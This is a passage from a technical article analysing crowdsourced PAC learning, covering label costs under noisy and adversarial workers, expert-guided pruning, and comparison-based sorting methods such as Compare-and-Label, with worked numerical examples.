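At a target error of 10%, the three-phase algorithm needs almost three times as many labels as BASELINE because it collects votes on more instances in total. The two methods need the same number of labels at a target between 2% and 3%. At 0.01%, the three-phase algorithm needs about 10.8 million labels, while BASELINE needs 200 million. The overhead approaches its limit of 2.5 only at error rates so low that few people would require them of a crowd-trained classifier.

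These figures somewhat understate the number of labels the algorithm needs. Screening 4,905 instances may yield only 140 of h₁'s mistakes, but the training set for h₂ should contain about 350. Finding that many could require a screening sample about two and a half times as large, and more false alarms would then go to a full vote. At ε = 0.01, the total could reach 616,000 labels, and most of the saving over BASELINE would disappear. At ε = 0.0001, the same correction raises the overhead from 11 to about 18, still far below 210.

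With a constant overhead, a more ambitious target therefore does not require more labels per example. However, a team that wants 99% accuracy from this crowd could save 40% of its labels or only about 13%, depending on constants that the theorem does not specify.

The algorithm is also as sensitive as BASELINE to the share of perfect workers. If 55% of workers are perfect instead of 70%, the total at ε = 0.01 rises to at least 6.5 million labels.

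At ε = 0.01, the three-phase algorithm has more than twice the overhead of the same-panel scheme, 86 against 38, and its overhead is lower only for smaller values of ε. At ordinary accuracies, it offers both a constant overhead and a light load. In the running example, a load of 1 requires 420,000 people. With a pool of 10,000, random assignment would still work, but each person would answer about 42 questions on average.

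### Workers who make random errors

The calculations for FILTER and for the majority votes require only that a randomly chosen worker labels any given instance correctly with probability at least 0.7. The algorithm therefore doesn't need 70% of workers to be perfect, which is hard to imagine for most tasks. A crowd in which 80% of workers err at most 12.5% of the time on every instance, and the rest are hostile, also meets the condition, since 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. Zeng and Shen observe more generally that Massart workers can replace perfect ones when reliable workers are in the majority.

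Heinecke and Reyzin (2019), in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, derive a similar extension for workers who make random errors. If a fraction α of workers make random errors at an average rate η̄ and the others behave arbitrarily, the algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues still works as long as α(1 − η̄) > ½. With α = 0.7, η̄ can be as high as 28%.

Their main result concerns a crowd with no hostile workers. Each of n workers has a hidden error rate η_i of at most ½ and mislabels each instance with that probability, however hard it is. A worker who sees the same instance twice gives the same answer both times. This is random classification noise with a separate rate for each person. It makes accurate workers worth identifying, because someone who does well on a few instances can be expected to do well on the rest.

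The algorithm first takes majority votes on a small set of instances to create an answer key. It then tests the workers against the key to find a good one. Finally, that worker labels a large number of new instances once each, and the algorithm chooses the classifier that disagrees with the fewest of these labels. Heinecke and Reyzin assume that it can find this classifier efficiently. Some of the worker's labels will be wrong, but if the noise is uniform at rate η, the algorithm can still succeed by increasing the number of examples by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)².

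If η̄ is the average error rate in the crowd and η* is the error rate of the best worker, the total number of labels is, up to constants and smaller logarithmic factors,

log²(n/δ) / ((1 − 2η*)²(1 − 2η̄)²) + (n + d/ε) · log(1/δ) / (1 − 2η*)².

The first term counts the labels needed to build the answer key. In the second, n comes from testing every worker and d/ε from the final round of labelling. Only the d/ε part grows as the target error shrinks, and its multiplier depends on the best worker's error rate instead of the average. If random workers provided the labels throughout, the multiplier would be 1/(1 − 2η̄)², which is 25 for a crowd that is wrong 40% of the time on average. If the best worker is wrong only 5% of the time, the algorithm reduces the multiplier to about 4.9, which includes Heinecke and Reyzin's allowance for choosing someone slightly worse than the best. The method suits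 tasks such as their example of identifying cat breeds, where most people know little but any large crowd contains a few enthusiasts.

The search takes fewer labels if the pool contains a perfect worker, because the learner can reject anyone who gets a single test question wrong. Suppose a pool of 1,000 workers has an average error rate of 30% and at least one perfect member, and the constants are again set to 1. An answer key of 40 instances takes about 3,700 labels, testing everyone on it takes 40,000, and the chosen worker then labels about 12,000 instances. The total is roughly 56,000 labels, compared with 420,000 for the three-phase algorithm. This comparison is approximate because Heinecke and Reyzin use a slightly different formula for the sample size.

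The saving has two drawbacks. The first is that a single person answers 12,000 questions. Heinecke and Reyzin reduce this load by dividing the final round among the best K workers, and they work out how large K must be if each person can answer at most a fixed number of questions. They choose the workers with bandit algorithms, which find the best of several options by trying them repeatedly.

The other drawback is a much stronger assumption about people's mistakes. A worker who is right about every typical instance but consistently wrong near the boundary could easily pass a 40-question test. If that worker then labelled the whole training set, the errors would all fall in one region, and the guarantee for uniform noise would no longer apply. The three-phase algorithm does not rely on any individual worker, so a worker like this is one of the 30% it can tolerate.

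Heinecke and Reyzin need no expert, even when perfect workers are a small minority, because they use the majority vote as the answer key. The number of labels needed to produce that key grows without limit as η̄ approaches ½.

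## When most workers are wrong: testing them with a trusted expert

Majority voting works only when most workers answer correctly, and on some questions they don't. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) report a survey that asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most respondents said yes, probably because they knew Philadelphia only as a large and historically important city. Zeng and Shen put the share of wrong answers at more than 60% and use the example to motivate a crowd model in which reliable workers are a minority. Weighting the votes by confidence would not have reversed the result, because respondents on both sides were about equally confident.

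Prelec and colleagues show that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if respondents reason perfectly. In their model, two-thirds of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and two-thirds say that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. On both questions, those who say yes are two-thirds sure and those who say no are five-sixths sure. Yet the correct answer is no for Philadelphia and yes for Columbia. The two cases differ in what people believed beforehand and in how they would have voted if the opposite were true, but these differences cannot be inferred from votes and confidence.

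Their solution is to ask people to predict how others will answer, and then to choose the answer that is more popular than predicted. People who knew about Harrisburg expected to be outnumbered, so "no" received more votes than the crowd had predicted. Across 490 questions, this rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting, and 48% fewer on state capitals. A follow-up, *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, applied the rule to football games, basketball games and US elections. The rule relies on honest predictions. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the researchers concede that people could try to subvert it but think this would be very hard. In the crowd model, though, bad workers may do anything, including misreporting their predictions.

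### Why the crowd's answers are not enough

Suppose that α = 0.2, so only one worker in five is perfect. The other workers could form four groups, each as large as the perfect group and each answering according to a different wrong classifier from the hypothesis class. The learner would see exactly the same answers if one of those four classifiers were the true one and the workers following it were the perfect ones.

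This limits every possible learner. If every two of the five classifiers disagree on more than 2ε of D, the learner's output can be within ε of at most one of them. Its success probabilities in the five cases therefore sum to at most 1, so in at least one case it succeeds with probability 20% or less. Asking more workers doesn't help, because their answers split in the same way. At α = ½, the same argument works with two groups, and in at least one case the learner succeeds with probability 50% or less.

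Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, describe the same symmetry in datasets. If half of the data is genuine and the other half has the same distribution shifted by a large amount, no method can tell which half is genuine. They study two ways around this. In list-decodable learning, which other researchers had introduced earlier, the learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. In their own semi-verified model, the learner receives n data points, of which an unknown subset of αn come from the distribution of interest and the rest can be anything. It also receives k verified points that are known to come from that distribution.

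Each model can be converted into the other. A learner given a list of m candidates should need only about log m verified points to pick a good one. Conversely, a learner that needs k verified points can work without them if it returns a list. It draws many sets of k points from the untrusted data and produces one candidate from each set, treating that set as verified. If a fraction α = 0.2 of the data is genuine and k = 3, a set is entirely genuine with probability 0.008, so 375 sets give a 95% chance that at least one is.

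Verified data does not guarantee an accurate answer. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that semi-verified learners built on earlier list-decodable algorithms had large errors because those algorithms produced only rough candidates. Without an expert, asking one random worker about each instance is even less reliable than it was with 70% perfect workers. For halfspaces and Gaussian instances, Zeng and Shen derive an error bound of (1 − α) + ε, which is 81% for α = 0.2 and ε = 0.01.

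With both a crowd and an expert, the learner can put the same instance to many workers and choose which instances the expert sees. In the example with five groups, it can look for an instance on which the groups disagree and ask the expert about it. The expert's answer shows which groups are wrong, and the learner can ignore them from then on. Each answer rules out at least one group, so only the perfect workers remain after at most four answers.

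### Dropping the workers who fail a question

Awasthi and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm that makes no assumption about how the bad workers divide. In the main step, which they call pruning, the learner asks workers questions and drops everyone who answers differently from the expert. It chooses the questions using the majority size, the fraction of workers who agree with the majority answer.

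If the majority is wrong about an instance, it contains no perfect workers, so it makes up at most a 1 − α fraction of the crowd. With α = 0.2, any answer that more than 80% of the crowd supports must be right. If support is 80% or less, the majority may be wrong, and the learner can ask the expert.

Suppose 20% of the crowd are perfect workers, and 60% of the crowd answers yes to the Philadelphia question. The expert says no, so the learner drops that 60%, and perfect workers now make up half of the remaining pool. If the majority were right on another question with the same split, the learner would drop the other 40%, and the perfect workers' share would rise from 20% to one-third. A question that divides the crowd is a good test because many workers fail it whichever answer is correct.

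If many bad workers answer an instance wrongly, the crowd splits, and the learner consults the expert and removes those who were wrong from the pool. If the bad workers instead agree with the perfect workers, the majority answer is correct and the learner can use it. The bad workers cannot create a false consensus, because the perfect workers always disagree with a wrong answer. A few bad workers can answer wrongly without triggering a test, but they are too few to change the majority answer.

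The learner estimates the majority size from a random sample of workers because it cannot poll the whole crowd. To label a set S of instances, it asks on the order of (1/α²) log(|S|/δ) workers about each one. With high probability, every estimate is then within α/8 of the true majority size. If the estimate is above 1 − α/4, or 95% in the example, the learner accepts the majority answer. The true majority size is then above 1 − 3α/8, which is larger than any wrong majority can be. Otherwise, the learner consults the expert. The true majority size is then at most 1 − α/8, so at least a fraction α/8 of the pool gave the wrong answer, and the learner removes those workers.

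To apply a test to a very large pool, the learner keeps a list of the instances the expert has labelled. It asks each new worker to label these first and ignores anyone who gets one wrong. After each expert answer, it updates α and restarts the algorithm with the smaller pool.

### Protecting the screening step

The rest of the algorithm follows the three-phase method for good crowds, except that it replaces each full majority vote with the larger vote just described and may restart. FILTER, which looks for mistakes made by the first classifier h₁, needs separate protection because it queries too few workers about each instance to measure the size of the majority.

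Bad workers could exploit this. Suppose 80% of workers are wrong about an instance and FILTER asks at most five questions. If h₁ is also wrong, FILTER should keep the instance but discards it about 97% of the time. If h₁ is right, FILTER should discard the instance but keeps it about 76% of the time.

Awasthi and colleagues therefore add a preliminary check, Phase 0, to make sure that such instances are rare. The learner draws a sample of order (1/ε) log(1/δ) instances, takes the majority vote on each, and prunes if it finds a good test, meaning an instance with majority size at most 1 − α/2. If it finds none, good tests probably make up no more than ε/4 of D. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 1,200 instances are enough, because the probability that they all miss a region that makes up 0.25% of D is just under 0.05.

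On all other instances, more than 1 − α/2 of the workers are right, which is over 90% when α = 0.2. FILTER works better there than it did with 70% perfect workers. It needs at most 1.25 labels on average for an instance that h₁ classifies correctly, and it discards at most one-ninth of h₁'s mistakes.

The remaining good tests are rare under D, but they can be ten times as common under D₂, the distribution on which the second classifier h₂ must be accurate. Half of D₂ consists of h₁'s mistakes, which make up 5% of D. If all the remaining good tests are mistakes of h₁, they could be 0.25% of D but 2.5% of D₂. FILTER may have removed them all from the training data, so h₂ may get all of them wrong.

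Awasthi and colleagues allow for this with a robust version of their super-sampling argument. Let D′ again be the distribution that h₂ actually learns from. Suppose it gives each instance at least c times its probability under D₂, except for some instances with total probability γ under D₂. Then every classifier f satisfies

error of f on D′ ≥ c · (error of f on D₂ − γ).

A classifier with error at most cγ on D′ therefore has error at most 2γ on D₂. With γ = 2.5%, this bound is 5%, as the final vote of three classifiers requires. The learner must train h₂ to half the error it would otherwise aim for, which roughly doubles the training set.

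### How many questions the expert must answer

Theorem 4.13 of Awasthi and colleagues states that this algorithm meets the PAC guarantee for any constant α > 0, in polynomial time. It uses O(1/α) golden queries and has a load of order 1/α. The number of label queries to the crowd is

m_L = O( m(ε, δ′)/α + log(1/δ′) · log(1/(εδ′))/(αε) + m(√ε, δ′) · log(m(√ε, δ′)/δ′)/α³ ),

where δ′ is a small constant times αδ. The first term comes from FILTER, the second from Phase 0, and the third from the votes in the other phases. For fixed α and δ, the overhead stays bounded as ε shrinks.

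The number of expert answers does not depend on ε. Awasthi and colleagues mention an earlier method, by Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, that finds the top-rated items in a collection using on the order of 1/ε² ratings from a trusted expert. The expert's work in that method grows with the required accuracy, though the two problems differ too much for a direct comparison.

Awasthi and colleagues' informal statement of the theorem gives a limit of 2/α golden queries, or 10 for α = 0.2, but the algorithm as written can use 30. Each restart removes at least a fraction α/8 of the pool and no perfect workers, so the share of perfect workers rises from α to at least α/(1 − α/8). The algorithm's value for 1/α falls by exactly 1/8 each time. It stops pruning when α exceeds ¾, so 1/α has to fall from 5 to below 4/3, which can take 30 restarts, each using one golden query.

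The informal limit fits a learner that drops at least α/2 of the pool each time. The reciprocal then falls by at least ½ per expert answer, and eight answers are enough. The written algorithm is only guaranteed to drop α/8, because it allows for errors in its estimates of the majority size. With exact sizes, the learner could consult the expert only when the majority size was 1 − α or less. It would then drop at least α of the pool each time and need only four answers.

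| What the learner does | Minimum share of the pool dropped | Fall in 1/α per expert answer | Most expert answers needed for α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows majority sizes exactly | α | 1 | 4 |
| Follows the informal account | α/2 | ½ | 8 |
| Follows the written algorithm | α/8 | ⅛ | 30 |

In general, a learner needs at least four expert answers. Suppose the five groups agree almost everywhere, but each has a small region where it contradicts the other four. An expert answer about one of these regions eliminates only that region's group, unless that group is the perfect one. After three answers, the learner may still have two groups left and no way to choose between them.

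All the figures in the table are worst cases, and real disagreements may be much more useful. In the Philadelphia example, one expert answer raised the share of perfect workers from 20% to 50%. The learner needs all 30 expert answers only if each test removes as few bad workers as possible, about 2.5% of the original crowd.

The bound on crowd labels needs two corrections. Phase 0 may run on the order of 1/α times, and each run asks on the order of 1/α² workers, times a logarithmic factor, about each instance, so the second term should have α³ in the denominator instead of α. Awasthi and colleagues also state that the overhead is O(1/α) once 1/(α²√ε) is at least log(m(√ε, δ)/(αδ)). But the third term is no larger than the first only if α²/√ε exceeds that logarithm. With α = 0.2 and d = 10, this happens only when ε is below about 0.0007%. Neither correction changes the conclusion that the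 overhead is bounded for a fixed α.

The bound itself is very large, though. In the running example, the Hoeffding bound requires about 8,600 votes per instance in Phase 0 to estimate the majority size to within 2.5 percentage points, or more than 10 million labels for 1,200 instances. With the small samples from the earlier calculation for good crowds, one complete run at α = 0.2 takes about 34 million labels even if the learner never restarts. A bound that accounted for how lopsided the votes are might reduce this about fivefold.

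By the Hoeffding figures, using the crowd costs less than having the expert label all 4,905 examples only if an expert answer costs more than about 7,000 times as much as a crowd answer. The theorem shows that a few expert answers can make a mostly hostile crowd usable, but this example requires an impractical number of crowd labels.

### Reliable workers who sometimes err

Pruning removes a worker after one wrong answer, so its analysis depends on workers who never make a mistake. Zeng and Shen replace these perfect workers with Massart workers, who err with probability at most η on any question. Some Massart workers will fail tests, but the learner still makes progress if the whole pool shrinks by a larger proportion than its reliable part.

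If α is now the fraction of Massart workers, up to a fraction ηα of the crowd may err along with all the adversaries. A wrong majority can then be as large as

1 − α + ηα = 1 − (1 − η)α.

This is the new threshold for trusting the majority. With α = 0.2 and η = 0.01, it is 80.2% instead of 80%. The learner again works with samples, accepting an answer when the majority size in the sample is at least 1 − (1 − η)α/4. When it consults the expert instead, it drops at least (1 − η)α/8 of the pool and at most about a fraction η of the reliable workers. The reliable share therefore goes from α to at least

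(1 − η)α / (1 − (1 − η)α/8).

This is an increase only if η < (1 − η)α/8. Zeng and Shen assume η < α/16, which is enough because 1 − η > ½.

Under this assumption, their Theorem 10, which is Theorem 4 in the conference version, gives the PAC guarantee in polynomial time. The number of verified queries is O(T(α, η)), where

T(α, η) = log((α − αη)/(α − η)) / log(1/(1 − η)).

The number of crowd labels is of order d · T(α, η) · log(1/δ)/(εα²), up to further logarithmic factors. For constant α, the labelling overhead and the number of verified queries are bounded. Zeng and Shen apply the same pruning rule to comparisons, and the expert answers some of them.

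The paper states that T(α, η) tends to 1/α as η tends to 0, which would match the earlier result for perfect workers. The limit is actually 1/α − 1, because for small η the numerator is approximately η/α − η and the denominator is approximately η. With α = 0.2, the limit is four instead of five, and a learner that knew the majority sizes exactly would also need four. The difference does not affect the theorem for the case where most workers are adversarial, because that theorem gives the number of queries only up to a constant factor.

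That constant is large. With α = 0.2 and η = 0.01, T(α, η) is 4.1, but the update rule allows up to 40 restarts before the reliable share reaches 70%, where Zeng and Shen's algorithm stops pruning. With perfect workers, it would allow up to 29. A worker who errs 1% of the time has only a 67% chance of remaining in the pool after 40 tests.

The condition η < α/16 is strict. If 20% of workers are reliable (α = 0.2), those workers must err less than 1.25% of the time on every question, including the hardest. A 5% error rate would meet the condition only if more than 80% of the crowd were reliable, and such a crowd would not need an expert. By comparison, the limit on the error rate was 28% for the three-phase algorithm with 70% reliable workers.

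The learner can count on each test to remove only a small part of the pool. With α = 0.2 and η = 0.05, a test could remove 5% of the reliable workers but only 2.4% of the whole pool, and the reliable share would fall from 20% to 19.5%. If 60% of the crowd failed the question, the same loss would not matter, because the reliable share would rise to 47.5%.

The proof would still work under a somewhat weaker condition. With α = 0.2, the reliable share rises at every restart for any η below about 2.4%, though an error rate of 2% could require as many as 71 restarts. Allowing each worker one or two failed tests might also help, because reliable workers would then not be removed for occasional mistakes. But adversaries would also stay longer, so the learner would probably need more expert answers.

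### What happens if the assumptions fail

One wrong answer from the expert would remove every perfect worker, since they would all have given the opposite answer. No later test could bring them back. If the expert errs independently on 1% of questions, the chance of at least one error in 30 answers is 26%. To keep this risk below 5%, the expert's error rate must be at most about 0.17%. The expert also sees only questions on which the crowd disagrees, and these may be harder than average.

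Taking the majority answer of several experts helps only if most of them get the question right. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to place artworks in price ranges. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had about a 30% chance of choosing a range above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only about 10% of the time. The professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so most guessed low.

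Workers who recognise test questions can also defeat pruning, because the learner assumes that a worker's answer to an instance does not depend on whether the instance is a test. The model does allow for bad workers who answer the tests correctly but other questions wrongly. The learner never treats passing a test as proof of reliability, and it can catch these workers when the crowd disagrees on another question.

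If the answers to the test questions leak, bad workers who would have failed now pass. The learner's estimate of α, the fraction of perfect workers, rises with every restart, although the true fraction stays at 20%. After 30 restarts, the estimate reaches 80% and the learner starts to use ordinary majority votes, which the bad workers can win. The same thing happens if workers notice that the tests come first and answer carefully only at the beginning. The learner could mix tests with real questions, but it would have to throw away real answers from everyone who failed. Replacing leaked tests would take more of the expert's time.

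The learner also needs a lower bound on α. If α is set to 0.2 when only 4% of workers are perfect, the other 96% can agree on a wrong answer. Their majority is above the 95% threshold, so the learner would usually accept the answer without consulting the expert. Setting α too low is safe but requires more votes. With α set to 0.05 instead of 0.2, the limit on restarts rises from 30 to 150, and each estimate of the majority size takes about 16 times as many votes.

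Finally, recruiting workers who fail the tests costs money. If the bad workers make the learner use all 30 expert answers, each test removes 2.5% of the original crowd, leaving a quarter after the last test. The learner must recruit four people on average to find one who passes. If each recruit stops at the first failure, the four answer about 77 test questions between them before the learner can ask one real question. Awasthi and colleagues' bound on label queries does not include these answers, because the proof counts only the labels the algorithm uses in each run. Asking successful recruits many real questions would spread the cost of testing but increase the load.

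## Replacing labels with comparisons: sort the instances, then search for the boundary

When workers can compare instances as well as label them, a learner can label thousands of instances after asking for only a dozen or so labels. A threshold function labels an instance positive when its score f(x) is above zero, so in a list sorted by score, every negative instance comes before every positive one. The learner can then find the boundary by binary search, as it did with the sorted blood-test readings. It repeatedly asks for the label of the middle remaining instance, and needs about log₂ n labels for n instances.

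### Eight patients

Suppose a hospital must decide which of eight patients, A to H, need intensive care, and that, for now, every answer is correct. The learner can sort the patients with Quicksort, a standard method that picks one item as a pivot, compares every other item with it, and then sorts the two resulting groups in the same way.

With B as the pivot, seven comparisons show that D, F and H are less ill than B, and that A, C, E and G are more ill. In the first group, D is the next pivot, and two comparisons give the order H, D, F. In the second group, three comparisons with G put C below it and A and E above it, and one more puts A below E. After 13 comparisons the learner has the full order:

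H < D < F < B < C < G < A < E

It now asks whether B, the fourth patient, needs intensive care. The answer is no, which settles H, D and F as well. Of the remaining four, it asks about G, and the answer is yes, which also settles A and E. It then asks about C, the only patient left, and the answer is no. Three labels have settled all eight patients, though some other boundary positions would have required four.

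The learner asked 16 questions in total, twice as many as if it had just requested eight labels. Sorting first is worthwhile only if comparisons are cheaper or more reliable than labels. But the saving in labels grows quickly with the length of the list, and a million sorted instances need only 20 labels.

### Why comparisons are not enough

The 13 comparisons are consistent with nine different sets of labels, from all eight patients needing intensive care to none of them. More comparisons would not help. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* that adding the same constant to every score moves the boundary but leaves every comparison unchanged. The learner therefore needs at least as many labels as it would to learn a cut-off on a line.

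A different kind of comparison can get around this. Cui and Sato (2020), in *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries*, propose a method that uses no labels and instead asks which of two instances is harder to classify. Harder instances lie closer to the boundary, so the learner uses the answers to pick a small set of instances to represent the boundary, then compares every other instance with them. In their analysis, 35 such instances are enough even if 40% of the ordinary comparisons are wrong. However, the method guarantees only that at most a small fraction of the labels it assigns are wrong, which is not enough for a learner that requires noise-free labels.

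A single question can also combine sorting and labelling. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask people to rank a few items and mark the last positive one. Four items allow 120 possible answers, compared with 16 when each item is labelled separately. In their experiments on classifying words as positive or negative, which used simulated annotators based on human data, a learner needed 191 ranking questions to reach 75% accuracy, compared with 1,310 single labels. However, people take longer to answer a ranking question.

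### Sorting when the answers are inconsistent

When comparisons form a cycle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A, no order agrees with all three. Ailon and Mohri (2007), in *An Efficient Reduction of Ranking to Classification*, studied this problem for search engines and recommendation systems, where a program first learns to compare two items and then has to rank a whole list. They showed that when the items belong to two classes, Quicksort with randomly chosen pivots produces a ranking that, on average, puts exactly as many pairs of items from different classes in the wrong order as the comparisons themselves did.

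To see why, suppose the answers for three items form a cycle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. If B is the pivot, Quicksort puts A before B and C after it, which overrules the answer that C is above A. Each of the three answers is equally likely to be overruled. If one item is positive and the other two are negative, the positive item is ranked above one negative and below the other, so one of those answers is right and the other is wrong. The third answer compares two negatives, so it does not affect the number of mistakes. Quicksort is as likely to overrule the right answer as the wrong one, so the expected number of mistakes stays the same.

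Ailon and Mohri also proved that Quicksort needs on the order of n log n comparisons on average, even when the answers contain cycles. If only the top k items matter, on the order of k log k + n comparisons are enough.

Xu and colleagues used this result to learn classifiers from both labels and comparisons, outside the crowd setting. Their method, ADGAC, sorts the instances with Quicksort and cuts the list into consecutive groups. It then runs a binary search over the groups, taking the majority of a few sampled labels in each group it visits. The groups are small enough that mistakes in the one containing the boundary do little harm. If only a small fraction of labels are wrong, of order ε, the number of labels ADGAC needs is at most of order

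log(1/ε) · log(log(1/ε)/δ).

This number of labels depends on neither the number of instances nor the VC dimension d. Xu and colleagues combined ADGAC with active learning, in which the learner chooses which instances to ask about. The number of labels was still independent of d, and the number of comparisons depended on d instead. An active learner that uses only labels needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) of them.

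However, ADGAC tolerates very few wrong comparisons. Suppose the sorted list is correct except that a block of positives, making up 1% of all instances, is swapped with an equally large block of negatives. Any cut-off then misclassifies at least 1% of instances, even though almost all comparisons are right, because two randomly chosen instances fall in opposite blocks with probability of only 0.0002. Xu and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner that uses labels only to place the cut-off can tolerate a comparison error rate of at most about ε², which is one pair in 10,000 for ε = 0.01.

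If 30% of the workers in a crowd are unreliable, a single worker may be wrong about 30% of pairs. But a crowdsourcing learner can ask other workers about the same pair, which the learner in the 2017 paper could not do.

### Compare-and-Label

Shen and Zeng adapted sorting and searching to the crowd by taking a majority vote on every question. Their procedure, Compare-and-Label, sorts a set of n instances with randomized Quicksort and asks several random workers about each pair. It then finds the boundary by binary search and asks several random workers for each label. Written in terms of the reliable fractions α for labels and β for comparisons, which must both exceed ½, the numbers of votes are

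votes per comparison = ln(3006 · n · log n / δ) / (2(β − ½)²)

votes per label = ln(3 · log n / δ) / (2(α − ½)²).

Both vote counts come from the same Hoeffding bound as the number of votes in BASELINE, the majority-vote method that labels every instance separately. The majority votes on labels have to be right only for the instances that the binary search visits, so the union bound covers about log₂ n majority votes instead of n.

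Proposition 3 of the paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Compare-and-Label sorts and labels every instance correctly. For fixed δ, it uses

m_L = O( log n · log log n / (α − ½)² ) and m_C = O( n · log² n / (β − ½)² ).

The number of instances n must be at least (3/δ)^(1/1000), a condition explained below.

To learn a classifier, the learner draws a sample, runs Compare-and-Label on it, and passes the labelled instances to a standard algorithm for learning from noise-free labels. Shen and Zeng call this the natural approach. By their Theorem 4, it meets the PAC guarantee in polynomial time for any distribution of instances. The labelling overhead tends to zero as ε shrinks, because the number of labels grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the sample size. The comparison overhead is O(log² n) for fixed β and δ.

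### The exponent 1/1000

The condition on n comes from the small chance that Quicksort chooses bad pivots and needs far more comparisons than usual. Shen and Zeng prove that the probability of needing more than (c + 2) · n · log n comparisons, where the logarithm is base 8/7, is at most 1/n^c. They require n to be at least (3/δ)^(1/c) so that this probability is at most δ/3. They choose c = 1000, which makes the condition very easy to satisfy. For δ = 0.05, n must be at least 1.004, so two instances are enough. However, this choice of c also puts a factor of 1,002 in the bound on the number of comparisons.

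They then build the same expression into the sample size, which becomes

n(ε, δ) = K · (1/ε) · (d log(1/ε) + (3/δ)^(1/1000)).

This formula differs from m(ε, δ) only in the last term, which used to be log(1/δ). For ordinary values of δ, the new term is smaller than the logarithm. It eventually grows much faster as δ tends to zero, but this has no practical importance because it overtakes the logarithm only when δ is below about 10^(−3,960). In the running example (d = 10, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05), the formula gives 4,706 instances, while the noise-free learner needs 4,905. The sample should be the larger of the two, so the calculations below use 4,905.

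Shen and Zeng note that they could use m(ε, δ) directly if they had a sorting algorithm whose failure probability fell fast enough. Merge sort, which repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones, would work because it always sorts 4,905 instances in at most 55,574 comparisons. Quicksort's tolerance of cycles is no advantage here, because the votes are meant to make every comparison correct.

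### A thousand labels and 19 million comparisons

Suppose 70% of workers are perfect on both labels and comparisons. The binary search visits at most 13 of the 4,905 instances and needs 84 votes on each, so it uses at most 1,092 labels, compared with 706,000 for BASELINE.

Sorting requires far more answers. Quicksort compares about 69,400 pairs on average, and Compare-and-Label collects 271 votes on each, for a total of 18.8 million answers. Compare-and-Label uses about 705,000 fewer labels than BASELINE, so it is cheaper only if a comparison costs less than 3.7% of what a label costs.

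Part of this total comes from loose constants. The proof allows for 313 million comparisons, although 4,905 instances form only 12 million pairs and Quicksort never compares the same pair twice. The calculation above uses the average number of comparisons instead, but the loose bound still raises the number of votes per pair through the factor of 3,006 inside the logarithm. A union bound over the pairs that Quicksort compares on average would require 191 votes per pair instead of 271. With merge sort, 188 votes per pair are enough, and the total falls to 10.4 million votes.

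Taking a fixed number of votes is also wasteful. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) describes a standard alternative of asking about each pair until one answer leads by a set margin, so easy pairs need fewer answers. In the running example, a lead of 18 is enough, which takes 45 answers on average if 30% of answers are wrong. Merge sort would then need about 2.5 million answers.

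But BASELINE can use the same rule. It then needs a lead of 14 on each instance, which takes 35 labels on average instead of 144, so its total falls from 706,000 labels to about 172,000. Stopping early therefore cuts the cost of both methods to about a quarter and hardly changes the price at which comparisons become worthwhile.

To change that price, the learner has to sort differently or sort less. Gu and Xu worked out how many answers a full sort requires when each answer is wrong with probability p and the learner can repeat questions. Voting on every pair takes on the order of n log² n answers, but researchers had known since 1994 that n log n is enough. Gu and Xu found the exact constant. For p = 0.3, the best possible method needs about

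10.5 · n · log₂ n

answers, ignoring terms that matter less as n grows.

The constant 10.5 has two parts. Specifying the order of n items takes about n log₂ n bits, and an answer that is wrong 30% of the time carries at most 0.119 bits, which accounts for 8.4. The other part, about 2.0, comes from the comparisons needed to confirm that each item belongs before the next, with an error probability of about 1/n per pair.

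Their algorithm saves comparisons by tolerating some errors at first. It sorts a small random sample of pivots, then places every other item between two pivots using a search that may occasionally go wrong. It takes great care only when sorting the short stretches between pivots, and at the end it corrects the positions of the few misplaced items.

For 4,905 instances, the formula gives about 630,000 answers, one-thirtieth of the figure for Compare-and-Label. This estimate is rough because the omitted terms may be large at this sample size. The formula also assumes that every answer has exactly a 30% chance of being wrong, as it would if the bad workers always lied. If they lied about only some pairs, the algorithm might need changes.

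Cui and Sato object to sorting the whole list, since the learner only needs to determine which side of the boundary each instance is on. In the hospital example, once B is labeled as not needing intensive care, the learner does not need to sort D, F and H. It could have requested B's label right after the first seven comparisons and continued with only A, C, E and G. That would have taken 10 comparisons instead of 13, and still three labels.

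This change saves many comparisons on a long list. The learner labels each pivot as soon as it has compared the other instances with it, then drops the side whose labels are now known. Wherever the boundary lies, this takes at most about 3.4 comparisons per instance on average, or 16,600 in the running example, compared with 69,400 for a full Quicksort. The learner labels a few more instances, about 17 on average instead of 13.

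| Method | Comparison answers | Labels | Labels BASELINE needs | Highest price of a comparison, relative to a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare-and-Label as published | 18.8 million | 1,092 | 706,000 | 3.7% |
| Merge sort, fixed number of votes | 10.4 million | 1,092 | 706,000 | 7% |
| Merge sort, stopping early | 2.5 million | 260 | 172,000 | 7% |
| Dropping the settled side, stopping early | 706,000 | 380 | 172,000 | 24% |
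| Best possible full sort, stopping early on labels | 630,000 | 260 | 172,000 | 27% |

The price of 3.7% is therefore specific to Compare-and-Label as published. With better methods, comparisons could be worthwhile at about a quarter of the price of a label. None of the methods in the table reduces the total number of answers when BASELINE also stops early, so they are worthwhile only if the crowd finds comparisons substantially easier than labels.

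### The cost per example keeps rising

Tighter constants do not change how the number of comparisons grows. Quicksort makes on the order of log n comparisons per instance, and each comparison needs on the order of log n votes, because one wrong vote anywhere can spoil the order. Multiplying the two gives the log² n in Theorem 4. The effect is visible in the running example as the target error falls:

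| Target error ε | Sample size | Labels, BASELINE | Labels, Compare-and-Label | Comparison answers per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4,905 | 706,000 | 1,092 | 3,836 |
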